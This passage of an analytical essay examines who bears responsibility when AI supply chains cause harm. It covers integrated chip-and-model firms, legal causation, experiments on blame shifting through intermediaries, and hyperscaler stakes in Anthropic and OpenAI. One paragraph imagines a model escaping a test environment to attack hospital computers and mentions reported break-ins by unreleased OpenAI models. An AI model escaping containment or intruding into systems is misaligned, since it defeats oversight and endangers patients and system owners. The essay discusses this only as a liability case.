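Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but often can't find out about connections further away. It can also know who the other companies are without knowing what they are doing.

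System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types anything, are a simple example. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but can see only that one, even though the model's behaviour depends on all of them.

An independent chip designer knows which cloud companies buy its processors and may know which lab is renting a particular cluster, but it is unlikely to see the results when that lab tests its newest model for dangerous skills. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the users of AI systems don't hear about risks that arise earlier in the chain: companies keep information secret for commercial reasons, they may not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks only appear when components from different companies interact. The same reasons seem to explain why suppliers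 don't hear about risks that arise later in the chain. Common ownership removes the commercial reason for secrecy. It also makes risks from interactions easier to find, because one company can test the chip, the model and the product together, but it doesn't help with risks that nobody has noticed.

When a chip designer and a lab merge, the combined company can therefore see further along the supply chain than either could alone. But once it sells access to its model, it still has to guess what thousands of customers are doing with it. Cobbe and colleagues think that often no company knows enough about both production and deployment, or controls them enough, to assess the risks reliably. An integrated firm that runs the model in its own products comes closest to having that knowledge and control.

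A separate supplier could also learn more about what happens further down the chain if it tried. Cobbe and colleagues mention identity and purpose checks on customers, like those banks use, and technical monitoring for misuse, but warn that these reveal only a step or two of the chain. A supplier with enough bargaining power could ask for a lab's test results as a condition of sale.

Blame depends partly on what a company should have known. A chip designer with no right to see a separate lab's test results can reasonably plead ignorance of them. An integrated firm can't do so for its own results, even if they never left the division that produced them, because someone with authority over both the chip and model divisions could have asked for them.

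### What the supplier can stop

After delivery, a chip designer can refuse to sell the lab more processors and can stop supporting the ones it has. A cloud company can suspend the lab's account. The lab can retrain the model, add safeguards, restrict access or abandon the project. An integrated firm can do all of these things, and it can act before training begins.

Some of this control lasts after release. Cobbe and colleagues observe that companies offering models over the internet keep the power to change the terms of use and to alter or withdraw the model, while disclaiming legal responsibility for what happens through it. (Microsoft helped fund the research group of two of the paper's three authors, though the paper criticises the big cloud companies.) A firm that publishes a model's weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, permanently gives up most of this power.

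The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, whom *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites, argue that accountability is coherent only when the same party has knowledge and control at the same time. In a fragmented chain, a company can easily have one without the other. For example, a lab's tests might show that a model in training is dangerous, and the lab might decide to carry on anyway. The cloud company could switch off the cluster, but it hasn't seen the tests. After a disaster, it could truthfully say that it would have acted had it known. The chip designer might hear about the tests from a former employee of the lab, but if it sold the chips two years ago, it could truthfully say that it could do very little.

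An integrated firm that carried on could plead neither ignorance of the danger nor lack of power to stop it. This seems to be integration's most important effect on responsibility, and it does not depend on Hart and Honoré. Someone who holds the risk theory, or who thinks that intervening choices are a lawyers' fiction, can still agree that a company which knows of a danger and can stop it bears more responsibility than one with only the knowledge or only the power.

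### What the chip is for

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people working on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Those who made general tools were especially likely to treat harm as the responsibility of someone further down the supply chain. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes gun barrels, and said he didn't know how he could stop the harm because he hadn't made the gun. The interviewees also believed that developers have more control over a system's effects when it has fewer possible uses. We can't tell from 27 interviews how common these attitudes are, but the reasoning behind them is respectable, because a general tool has many good uses and its maker can rarely tell which customers plan to misuse it.

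A company that builds chips for its own frontier model is more like a manufacturer that installs the pipe-making machine in its own gun factory. Google plans its TPUs with the people who develop Gemini, and it is reportedly working on a chip, "Frozen v2", that would run only Gemini, so it can't claim ignorance of what such chips are for.

Google can still claim that it meant no harm. Lawyers have a maxim that intended consequences are never too remote. *Novus Actus and Beyond* offers the justification that an unforeseeable harm gives a person no reason to hold back unless they are aiming at it. Google aims at a capable and profitable model, and it would at most have foreseen a catastrophe. Its purpose in designing the chip therefore ties it closely to the model and much less closely to the harm.

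Purpose only partly separates integrated firms from independent ones. Nvidia surely designs its processors with large language models in mind and knows who its biggest customers are, but it usually doesn't build a chip for a single model or family of models.

### One harmful model in two supply chains

Suppose a model gives a small group expert help with a pathogen, and the group uses the pathogen to kill thousands of people. The table shows the decisions that led to those deaths.

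| Decision | Fragmented chain | Integrated firm | Does an outsider's choice disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the chip | Chip designer | The firm | This is the starting point |
| Manufacture the chip | Contractor | Contractor | No |
| Install the chips and provide computing | Cloud company | The firm | Yes |
| Train the model | Lab | The firm | Yes |
| Test and release the model | Lab | The firm | Yes |
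| Build a product on the model | Software company | The firm or a customer | Only for the firm's own products |
| Carry out the attack | Users | Users | No |

When separate firms make up the supply chain, a cloud company, a lab and a software company all make choices after the chip designer has finished. In an integrated firm, all three may be part of the same company as the designer. The only outside parties left between the chip designer and the harm are then the contractor, who builds to order, and the attackers.

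The attackers are a serious problem for the argument about intervening choices. They act freely and knowingly, and they intend to exploit what the model offers. Hart and Honoré's formula, strictly applied, relieves everyone before them of responsibility in both chains, so it makes no difference that an integrated firm has fewer links before the attack.

Common ownership makes a difference here only if the attackers' actions do not fully relieve the companies of responsibility, and there is good reason to think they do not. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, a third party's conduct may break the chain of causation if it is deliberate, or so unreasonable that it eclipses the defendant's negligence. But a decorator who leaves a client's door unlocked remains liable when a thief walks in, because keeping thieves out was part of his duty. Preventing misuse is likewise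 one of the main purposes of a model's safeguards, and whoever stores the weights ought to protect them from a thief who would copy them and strip the safeguards out. When the companies are separate, these duties fall mainly on the lab and the chip designer can say it never had them, whereas an integrated firm has them regardless of what its chip division does.

A model might also escape from a test environment and attack hospital computers without anyone having told it to, rather as unreleased OpenAI models reportedly broke into Hugging Face's systems. This case involves no malicious user or thief, only the model's own decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says that the user of an agentic system sets the goal while the system works out how to reach it, and some of its choices may surprise everyone. But Hart and Honoré wrote about human acts, and modern law, as Honoré notes, holds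 only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. Unless that changes, the model does not count as an intervening agent, and its decision relieves nobody of responsibility. The last human choices are the developer's, and in an integrated firm no outsider's decision about the model comes between supplying the chip and the harm.

Integration thus removes the most outside choices in accidents and losses of control. But in these cases the lab may have been only negligent, and its choice would then not have relieved a separate supplier of responsibility anyway. When somebody does intend the harm, it is usually a user or a thief, whose choice comes between the supplier and the harm whether or not the supplier owns the lab. The argument from intervening choice therefore has its full force only when a lab is reckless and no malicious outsider is involved. This covers fewer cases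 than it first appears to, but they still matter because a race between labs could produce that kind of recklessness.

### If Google spun off its chip division overnight

Suppose Google turns its TPU division into a separate company overnight and gives the new company's shares to Google's shareholders. The same engineers keep working on the same plans for the next chips, a long-term contract commits the new company to supplying Google, and the joint design work with DeepMind continues. The next day, Google starts training a model that later causes a disaster.

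If we simply count other agents' choices, the chip business gains an excuse when it is split off from the rest of the firm, because a different company decided to train and release the model. That is hard to believe, because only the paperwork has changed. A merger seems to change nobody's responsibility for much the same reason. If paperwork could create such an excuse, every integrated firm could easily obtain one by splitting up.

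Google's responsibility as the developer barely changes. It still trains, tests and releases the model, and it is still responsible for the chips it designed before midnight. The engineers' responsibility doesn't change either. Only the chip business's responsibility could plausibly change, and that business is operating exactly as before.

The best reply is that ownership matters only as evidence of control, knowledge and purpose. When we hear that Google owns its chip division, we infer that Google can give it orders, read its files and decide what its chips are for. The spin-off case keeps all of that the same, so the change in ownership is not evidence of any change in control, knowledge or purpose. Similarly, living next door is evidence that someone heard a quarrel, but her address adds nothing once we know exactly what she heard. In their map of the industry, Cen and colleagues put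 "ownership and control" into a single category of relationship. That is sensible for sorting thousands of news reports, but in the spin-off case ownership changes while control does not.

English courts seem to consider similar factors. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports a judge's summary of what matters when a third party intervenes: whether the later conduct turned the original wrong into mere history, whether it was deliberate or wholly unreasonable, whether it was foreseeable, and whether it was wholly independent of the defendant. None of these four questions concerns ownership. Google's decision to train is deliberate, but the new chip company foresaw the training, contracted to supply chips for it and helped to plan for it.

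A defender of Hart and Honoré could plausibly object that, for people, the line between doing something and helping someone else do it matters in itself, not just as evidence of something further. A burglar is worse than the shopkeeper who sold him the crowbar, and not only because the burglar knew more. But the boundaries between companies are too easy to redraw to carry the same moral weight as those between people. A company can come very close to splitting overnight into two companies with the same plans, which a person can't do.

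A spin-off might also change more than who owns the chip team. Google's board could no longer give the team orders, and the new company's own board might refuse to renew the contract. If that board is free to refuse, it is responsible for choosing to keep supplying Google. Within a few years the company might be selling most of its chips to other customers, and DeepMind might have stopped sharing its plans with it. The company's responsibility for what Google trains on its newer chips would then be different, because its control, knowledge and purpose would be different.

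The reply concedes a good deal. If ownership is only evidence, the premise that an integrated supplier makes the dangerous decision itself does no work of its own, and the whole case rests on what the supplier knows, can stop and intends. An independent chip designer that helped to plan a lab's training runs, saw its test results and could halt the work would be as close to the harm as a division under the same roof. A company that owned a chip maker purely as an investment, with no say in its business and no view of its customers, would be hardly closer than a stranger. (The law is less flexible. Google is ordinarily liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, and ordinarily not for those of an independent supplier's employees, so some of the liability could move overnight even if none of the blame did.)

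A company that supplies chips and also trains models can be closer to the harm from one model than from another. Google trains Gemini on its TPUs and rents the same chips to outside developers. It knows how Gemini performs in tests, controls the model and designs chips with it in mind. It can cut off an outside lab's computing, but it may never see that lab's test results, and it did not design the chip with the lab's model in mind.

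## Experiments on blame for harm done through someone else

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether another person's free choice relieves an earlier party of responsibility. Most people seem to think it does, at least in part. In laboratory games and surveys, they usually treat someone who causes harm through another party more leniently than someone who causes it directly, sometimes even when the other party had no real choice. If the public judges AI companies the same way, it will probably treat a separate chip supplier more leniently after a disaster than an integrated firm, whether or not the supplier deserves it.

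### Handing over an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One player, the chooser, could give everybody five points, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two, the receivers. He could also hand the decision to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split and could not refuse to decide. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. The receivers had to say in advance what they would do in every situation, so each of them decided whether to punish choosers who were unfair and choosers who delegated.

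When the chooser imposed the unfair split himself, the receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him and 0.75 from the second player, who had done nothing. When he delegated and the delegate picked the unfair split, they took 1.31 from the chooser and 3.96 from the delegate. Together the pair lost about five points either way, so delegating mostly moved the punishment from the chooser to the delegate. The chooser still lost some points, perhaps because he could have guaranteed a fair split.

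Choosers seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated in the version with punishment, compared with 17% in the version without it. Delegating also had a higher expected score (5.93 points) than choosing the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73).

Bartling and Fischbacher also ran three variants. In one, the chooser could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. In another, the chooser could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split. In the last, people played the original game for ten rounds in changing groups. The table shows the average number of points that receivers deducted when the unfair split resulted.

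| Version | From a chooser who picked it himself | From a chooser who delegated | From the delegate who picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | No delegate |
| Chooser can only be fair or delegate | Not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

Delegating to a die protected choosers from punishment much less than delegating to a person did. Receivers' punishments showed no trend over the ten rounds, while the share of choosers who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

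The design probably exaggerates how much blame shifts from the chooser to the delegate. Each receiver had only seven punishment points, so anyone who punished the delegate as much as possible had none left for the chooser. This limit mattered to many receivers, since 29 of 71 in the original game used all seven points on a chooser who had been unfair himself.

Delegation in this game also did little extra harm. About 60% of the delegates chose the fair split, and unfair splits were about as common with delegation (39%) as in a version with punishment but no delegation (38%). Delegation did more harm in the experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), where people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing.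 One possible reason for the difference is that a person who hires an agent can look for a stingy one, while Bartling and Fischbacher's choosers had to take the delegate they were given.

But in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to delegate and found that those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. The selfish people apparently chose not to delegate. So although delegation reliably reduces punishment in these games, it doesn't reliably make the outcome worse.

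### Intermediaries who could not have helped

Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates could have been fair, so it made some sense to punish them. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested what happens when the intermediary has nothing to decide. One player had the right to split $10 with a poorer player, and could first sell that right to an intermediary at any price up to $10. The intermediary already had $5 and could not refuse to buy. If the price was $10, nothing remained to share, so the seller ended up with $10 and the poorer player with nothing, just as if the seller had kept all the money.

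A fourth player could then reduce the first player's winnings. On average, fourth players took away $5.22 from a first player who kept the $10 directly and $4.30, about 18% less, from one who sold the right for $10. Coffman considered whether they had forgotten the intermediary's $5 and mistaken the sale for a kindness to someone with no money, but the difference remained in an analysis designed to exclude this possibility.

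Coffman found a smaller and less consistent effect than Bartling and Fischbacher did. Of Coffman's 64 participants, 28 never punished the direct route more harshly than the indirect one. In a related game, where the first player could allow a third party to take money, using the third party made no reliable difference to punishment. In a reworded version of the original game with 24 people, participants punished the indirect route less when the first player made $10 ($6.38 against $7.67), but not when the profit was $8 or less.

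Oexl and Zachary Grossman let the intermediary choose only between two unfair splits. People still punished the first player less for going through the intermediary than for being unfair directly. They also punished the intermediary more than they would have if the first player had chosen the split. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only set off a random draw between the two splits. Making a choice seems to attract blame even when every option is bad.

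Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that these games may not measure blame. Someone who takes money from a richer player may only want to even things out, and participants may not think an unequal split is immoral. Hill instead had participants read short stories about a legislature that handed policy decisions to a government agency, and asked them about blame directly. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through the agency, even if the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

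Using an intermediary may change what people are willing to do as well as how others judge them. Agencia SINC, a Spanish science news service, reported a bribery experiment by Drugov and colleagues in which an intermediary only passed on information and money. The intermediary's presence still made corruption more common, which the researchers had not expected.

### Selling a drug instead of raising its price

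In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which raised the prices. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck had not raised the price itself, but it had probably foreseen the increase and may have profited from it. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) based stories about an unnamed company on this case.

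One group of people read that a company raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Another group read that the company sold the rights to a smaller company, which then charged $15. On a scale from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10, the first group rated the original company's conduct 6.85 and the second group rated it 5.05, although the sale led to a higher price. People who read both stories judged the sale to be worse, with an average of 0.94 on a scale from −5 (the direct price rise was much worse) to 5 (the sale was much worse).

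Paharia and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other stories. In one, a developer either cleaned up 40% of the poison on a building site or sold the site to a company that cleaned up none of it. In the other, a power company either weakened a coal plant's pollution controls or sold the plant to a company that weakened them further. The results were similar:

| Story | Rating of direct harm | Rating of the sale | Side-by-side average (above 0 means the sale was worse) |
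|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Poisoned land | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
| Coal plant | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

These stories combine an indirect route with greater harm, so they can't show how much the route alone matters. Paharia and colleagues therefore wrote versions of the drug story in which the price always rose to $9. They also varied what the first company knew and controlled. In one version, it knew before the sale that the buyer would raise the price. In another, it kept the drug and paid the second company $100,000 to sell it for $9 under its own name, making the second company little more than a front.

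They gave 518 residents of Kentucky one version each, and then asked people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to rate all four versions, using 43 of their responses:

| What the first company did | People who read one version | People who read all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
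| Paid another company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read all four versions judged the company just as harshly for using a front or knowingly selling the rights as for raising the price itself. They were more lenient only when its knowledge and control were unclear. People who read only one version judged the company somewhat less harshly when it acted indirectly, even if it had arranged everything.

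In another experiment, some participants read that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. Those who considered this motive before rating the company gave it 5.42, and those who considered it afterwards gave it 4.40. A company that raised the price directly got 6.36. The two groups that considered the motive found it about equally plausible, so Paharia and colleagues concluded that people don't think of such motives unless prompted.

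They also asked 743 people whether they would hire an underpaid cleaner. On a scale from 0 to 10, people were somewhat more willing to pay an agency $6.50 an hour (3.61) than to pay a cleaner $7 directly (3.05), but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw both offers preferred to pay the cleaner directly (3.92 against 3.44). Buyers of AI services may likewise care less about a supplier's conduct when they buy through another company, but a small difference in answers about cleaners is weak evidence for this.

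### Is the leniency a bias?

Paharia and colleagues think it is. One of their reasons is that people's judgements are inconsistent, since the same sale can't be both better and worse than the price rise. That is true, but it doesn't show which judgement is wrong. Someone who reads only one story has nothing to compare $15 a pill with, while someone who reads both will readily notice that $15 is more than $9. Paharia and colleagues accept that comparing cases can also mislead people, by drawing attention to whatever is easy to compare.

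The versions with equal prices are better evidence, and they support both readings. People who saw all four versions still judged the plain sale much less harshly than the direct price rise. They evidently thought, reasonably, that a company that sells a drug often has less knowledge of what will happen to it and less control over it. Their leniency disappeared once they learned that the company had known what would happen or had arranged it. This is how people would judge if they treated another company's involvement only as evidence of what the first company knew and could control.

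People who saw only one version behaved differently. Telling them about the company's knowledge and control closed only about half the gap between the plain sale and the direct price rise. The other half, 0.83 points, is hard to justify, since the second company supplied only its name and its distribution channels, at a price fixed in the contract. The second company agreed to the arrangement and deserved some of the blame, but that doesn't reduce the first company's guilt. Paharia and colleagues suspect that people often think of blame as a fixed quantity to be divided among the guilty.

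The $10 sales in Coffman's experiment are also hard to defend, because the seller knew exactly what would happen and nobody else could have prevented it. In the version Coffman called the reflection treatment, the seller was still punished less for acting through someone else, so a little extra thought may not be enough to remove this leniency.

Bartling and Fischbacher's original game is a harder case, because it was reasonable to punish choosers less for delegating than for picking the unfair split. Delegating gave them less control over the result and gave the receivers a good chance of a fair one. The comparison with the die is more revealing, because the die and the human delegates both produced the unfair split 40% of the time. Participants did not know how often delegates were unfair, but when Bartling and Fischbacher asked other people to guess, the average answer was 34%. Using the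 die or a person therefore exposed receivers to about the same risk and gave choosers about the same knowledge and control. Yet receivers took 2.98 points from choosers who used the die and 1.31 from those who used a person.

Whether this difference is a mistake depends on whether Hart and Honoré or the defenders of the risk theory are right. On Hart and Honoré's view, the receivers were right to treat the two choosers differently, because a free and deliberate human act came between the chooser and the harm in only one case. On the risk theory, people are responsible for the risks they create, so the two choosers did the same thing and deserved the same punishment. Experiments of this kind can't settle the dispute, because they show only that ordinary people side with Hart and Honoré.

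Ordinary judgement also depends on luck, which even its defenders might find awkward. Receivers took 1.31 points from a chooser whose delegate was unfair but only 0.24 from one whose delegate was fair, although both choosers had taken the same gamble with other people's money. If the public judges AI companies like this, it will hardly blame one that takes a reckless risk but causes no harm. Blame would then be a poor way to prevent catastrophes, because it would come only after one had happened.

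The evidence suggests that some of the leniency is good judgement and some is bias. People are right to go easier on a company that knew less or could do less, but probably wrong to do so because it used a powerless intermediary or a front.

### When delegation gives less protection

In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how money would be divided. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily for unfair divisions if the spokesperson made the announcement. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news. The spokespeople only announced decisions that others had made, so an intermediary may protect people from blame only if it appears to do more than pass on their decisions.

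The party that makes a decision can also attract more blame than the one that carries it out. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues gave 144 people a story closely based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One company owned the drilling rig, another installed it, and a third leased it and made all the decisions about installation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the deciding company's blame at 78.8, the installer's at 60.8 and the owner's at 46.5. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates and Paharia and colleagues' drug buyers also made the harmful decision, and people in the game punished the delegates for it.

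The oil story is imperfect evidence, because the deciding company had also failed to set off a safety device. But it resembles an AI supply chain more than most of the other experiments. The rig's owner had leased out expensive equipment, much as a cloud company does, and people blamed it a good deal even though another company had made the decisions. The three ratings add up to 186, so people don't always treat blame as a fixed sum. When Gantman and colleagues told them to divide exactly 100% between the companies, they gave the decider 44%, the installer 32% and the owner 22%.

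Researchers disagree about who gets blamed when people act one after another. In 2015, Bartling and colleagues found that when three people voted in turn on an unfair split, recipients most heavily punished the voter who decided the outcome. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, tested this with 270 participants. She made one split the default and, in some groups, used school grades to decide who got to vote. Under these conditions, recipients mainly punished whoever was first to choose the unfair split. But Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*, used five voters and found extra punishment for the deciding voter but not for the first. They also found that individuals followed quite different rules, and some hardly punished anyone.

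The order of decisions could matter to chip suppliers, because they act early in the chain and the lab that releases the model acts late. A public that blames whoever started the chain of events would be harder on suppliers than one that blames whoever made the final decision. But the analogy is loose, because selling a processor is different from voting for a catastrophe. Kraus's result also concerns group votes, so it casts little doubt on the finding that a single person can shift punishment by delegating.

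Outside the laboratory, blame also seems to depend on what people expect of a leader. According to *Autocratic blame games*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, the public tends to blame presidents and prime ministers for bad outcomes however much they delegate, because it expects them to govern, but is more willing to excuse monarchs who share power with ministers or a parliament. A company that presents itself as running everything from the chip to the chatbot may likewise be blamed for harm even when it delegated the work involved.

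### How the public might judge an integrated firm

After a disaster with one of its own models, an integrated firm would be in roughly the position of the chooser who picked the unfair split himself. It decided to train and release the model, and unlike an independent chip designer, it could not shift most of the blame to a separate lab. The experiments therefore suggest that people would judge it more harshly than a separate supplier of the same chips. Some of that difference would be fair, because the integrated firm would normally have known more and been able to do more, but some would come from undeserved leniency towards the supplier.

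The comparison concerns the firm as a supplier. A lab that bought its chips elsewhere would also be the one making the decisions, so the experiments give no strong reason to think people would judge it more gently than the integrated firm.

Even when one company owns the chips, cloud and model, the public might still see its employees as intermediaries. In three experiments reported in Sevier's *Vicarious Windfalls*, mock jurors in a lawsuit over toxic harm considered both the employee who had caused the harm and the company that employed him. They were less willing to hold the company liable than the employee, and they awarded significantly lower punitive damages against it, contrary to the common belief that jurors like to punish rich companies. Business experience made no difference. An integrated firm might therefore benefit from blaming a careless engineer or a single division, even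 though vicarious liability exists partly to prevent companies from leaving victims with nobody who can pay.

It is less clear whether people would be harsher on one large company than on several smaller ones that together caused the same disaster. LMU's *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions* (2022) reports that people tend to judge groups more leniently than individuals who commit the same wrong. Several companies in a supply chain look more like a group than one company does. But a company with a hundred thousand employees is also a group, and people may see it as either an individual or a group.

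An integrated firm may also get more credit when things go well. Coffman found that people rewarded charitable giving less when it passed through an intermediary. If Gemini helped cure a disease, Google's chip designers might share in the praise more easily than Nvidia's would if another company's model, trained on Nvidia chips, did the same.

These experiments are weak evidence about AI companies. Bartling and Fischbacher's participants were students playing for a few francs, and some of Paharia and colleagues' answered questions in return for a candy bar. The harm in the games was the loss of a few points, which is very different from a pandemic. The games involved individuals rather than companies, and the stories about companies were only a few sentences long. None of the experiments was about AI, and none varied who owned a supplier while keeping the supplier's knowledge and control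 the same. They support a guess about the direction of the public's judgement, but not an estimate of how large the difference would be.

The difference might also shrink as the facts came out. People in Paharia and colleagues' experiments stopped judging indirect harm more leniently when they could compare cases and knew what the first company had known. An inquiry into an AI disaster would collect a supplier's emails, contracts and warnings, and journalists would compare the supplier's conduct with that of the integrated firms. A chip designer that had kept supplying a lab after seeing its alarming test results might get little blame in the first week but much more in the inquiry's final report.

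## Partner labs and rival labs that depend on an integrated firm

Anthropic and OpenAI are partner labs, separately governed developers that a hyperscaler finances and supplies with computing. They decide for themselves what to train and when to release it, but they do much of the work on computers belonging to companies that partly own them and sell competing models. If one of the labs' models caused a disaster, Amazon, Google or Microsoft could say that the lab had made the dangerous decision. The strength of that excuse depends largely on what the partnership lets the hyperscaler know and do.

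### Stakes and contracts

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. Anthropic's seven founders keep control through a special share. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts their voting power at 50.1%.

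Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6%, but they can convert only while the stake is 12% or less. Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the IPO. The extra shares would not give Amazon votes, because its shares become voting stock only once it sells them, as Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explains. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's contract caps its stake at 15%. In April, Google pledged up to $40 billion more, $30 billion of it tied to milestones.

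Much of the money that Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic comes back to them as payment for computing. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In a funding statement that the investor GIC posted, Anthropic calls Amazon's cloud its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

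Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but later investors have diluted that share. Amazon, one of those investors, bought about 5% for $50 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*. Microsoft objected to Amazon's deal but did not sue (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and in April 2026 it agreed to looser terms with OpenAI, set out in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*. OpenAI's products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them, but OpenAI may now sell them through any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

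| Term | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 14.6% | 13.4% | About 27% in October 2025, since diluted | About 5% |
| Votes or board role | No votes | No votes | Gave up its board observer in July 2024 | Preferred stock |
| Computing the lab has agreed to buy | At least $110 billion | At least $121.3 billion | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | About 2 gigawatts, growing from 2027 |
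| Custom chips | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium | More than a million TPUs | Joint work on new chips | The same 2 gigawatts, all Trainium |
| Exclusivity | None | None | None since April 2026 | The February 2026 deal made Amazon the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for AI agents |
| Rights to models | Resale | Resale | Licence to models and products until 2032 | Resale |

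A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Trainium figures come from Amazon. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* quotes the statement by Microsoft and OpenAI that describes the joint chip work. Amazon's preferred stock in OpenAI will become common stock if OpenAI goes public, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, which owes it at least $44.9 billion for computing by 2033, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). So Amazon and Microsoft each have money in both labs.

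### What regulators made of the partnerships

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity, a share of revenue in some cases, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. Staff warned that this could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers, and that the cloud companies could get sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. Staff did not decide whether any deal amounted to control.

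The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to address control more directly, because it can investigate a partnership as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over the other's policy. The deal must also pass a test of size. The CMA reached a different answer in each case:

- Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024): the deal failed the size tests, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
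- Google and Anthropic (November 2024): Google had not acquired material influence.
- Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025): Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but had not gone on to acquire control of OpenAI's policy, so there was no new merger to investigate.

These decisions are not findings about responsibility. The Amazon decision leaves the question of influence open. The Google decision is more informative, but it concerns commercial policy, roughly how a company competes and what it sells. A cloud company can switch off a lab's cluster even if it has no influence over the lab's prices. It may also have considerable influence over the lab's strategy without ever having seen a safety test.

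The decisions are also out of date. Microsoft has since lost its exclusive rights and presumably some of its influence. Google still has no votes in Anthropic, but Anthropic now owes it far more. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry as its chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, though she was also talking about competition.

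### How to grade an accomplice

A backer that doesn't control a lab may still be complicit in the lab's wrongdoing. The fullest account of how bad that is comes from *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. One of their main cases is the aid given to Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Many of the killers had fled with the refugees and ran the camps, so the agencies that fed the refugees also helped the killers regroup. Lepora and Goodin hold that the aid workers could still be complicit even though they didn't want this, because complicity requires a contribution to someone else's wrong that the contributor knew about or should have known about, but does not require a shared aim.

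They grade complicity by four factors:

1. How bad the principal's wrong is.
2. How responsible the accomplice is for its own contributing act. This depends on whether it acted voluntarily, whether it knew (or should have known) that it was contributing, and whether it knew or should have known that the principal was doing wrong.
3. How much the act contributed. This depends on such things as how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, whether the helper could take it back and whether the helper joined in the planning.
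4. How far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

In outline, blame is the product of the first three factors, plus shared purpose, which is also weighted by responsibility. An accomplice that bears no responsibility for its act therefore gets no blame, however terrible the result, while one that only lacks a shared purpose avoids just the blame that shared purpose would have added. Nobody can put real numbers on these factors, but the structure is useful for showing which facts could excuse a supplier completely and which could only help a little.

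### Google as an accomplice of Anthropic

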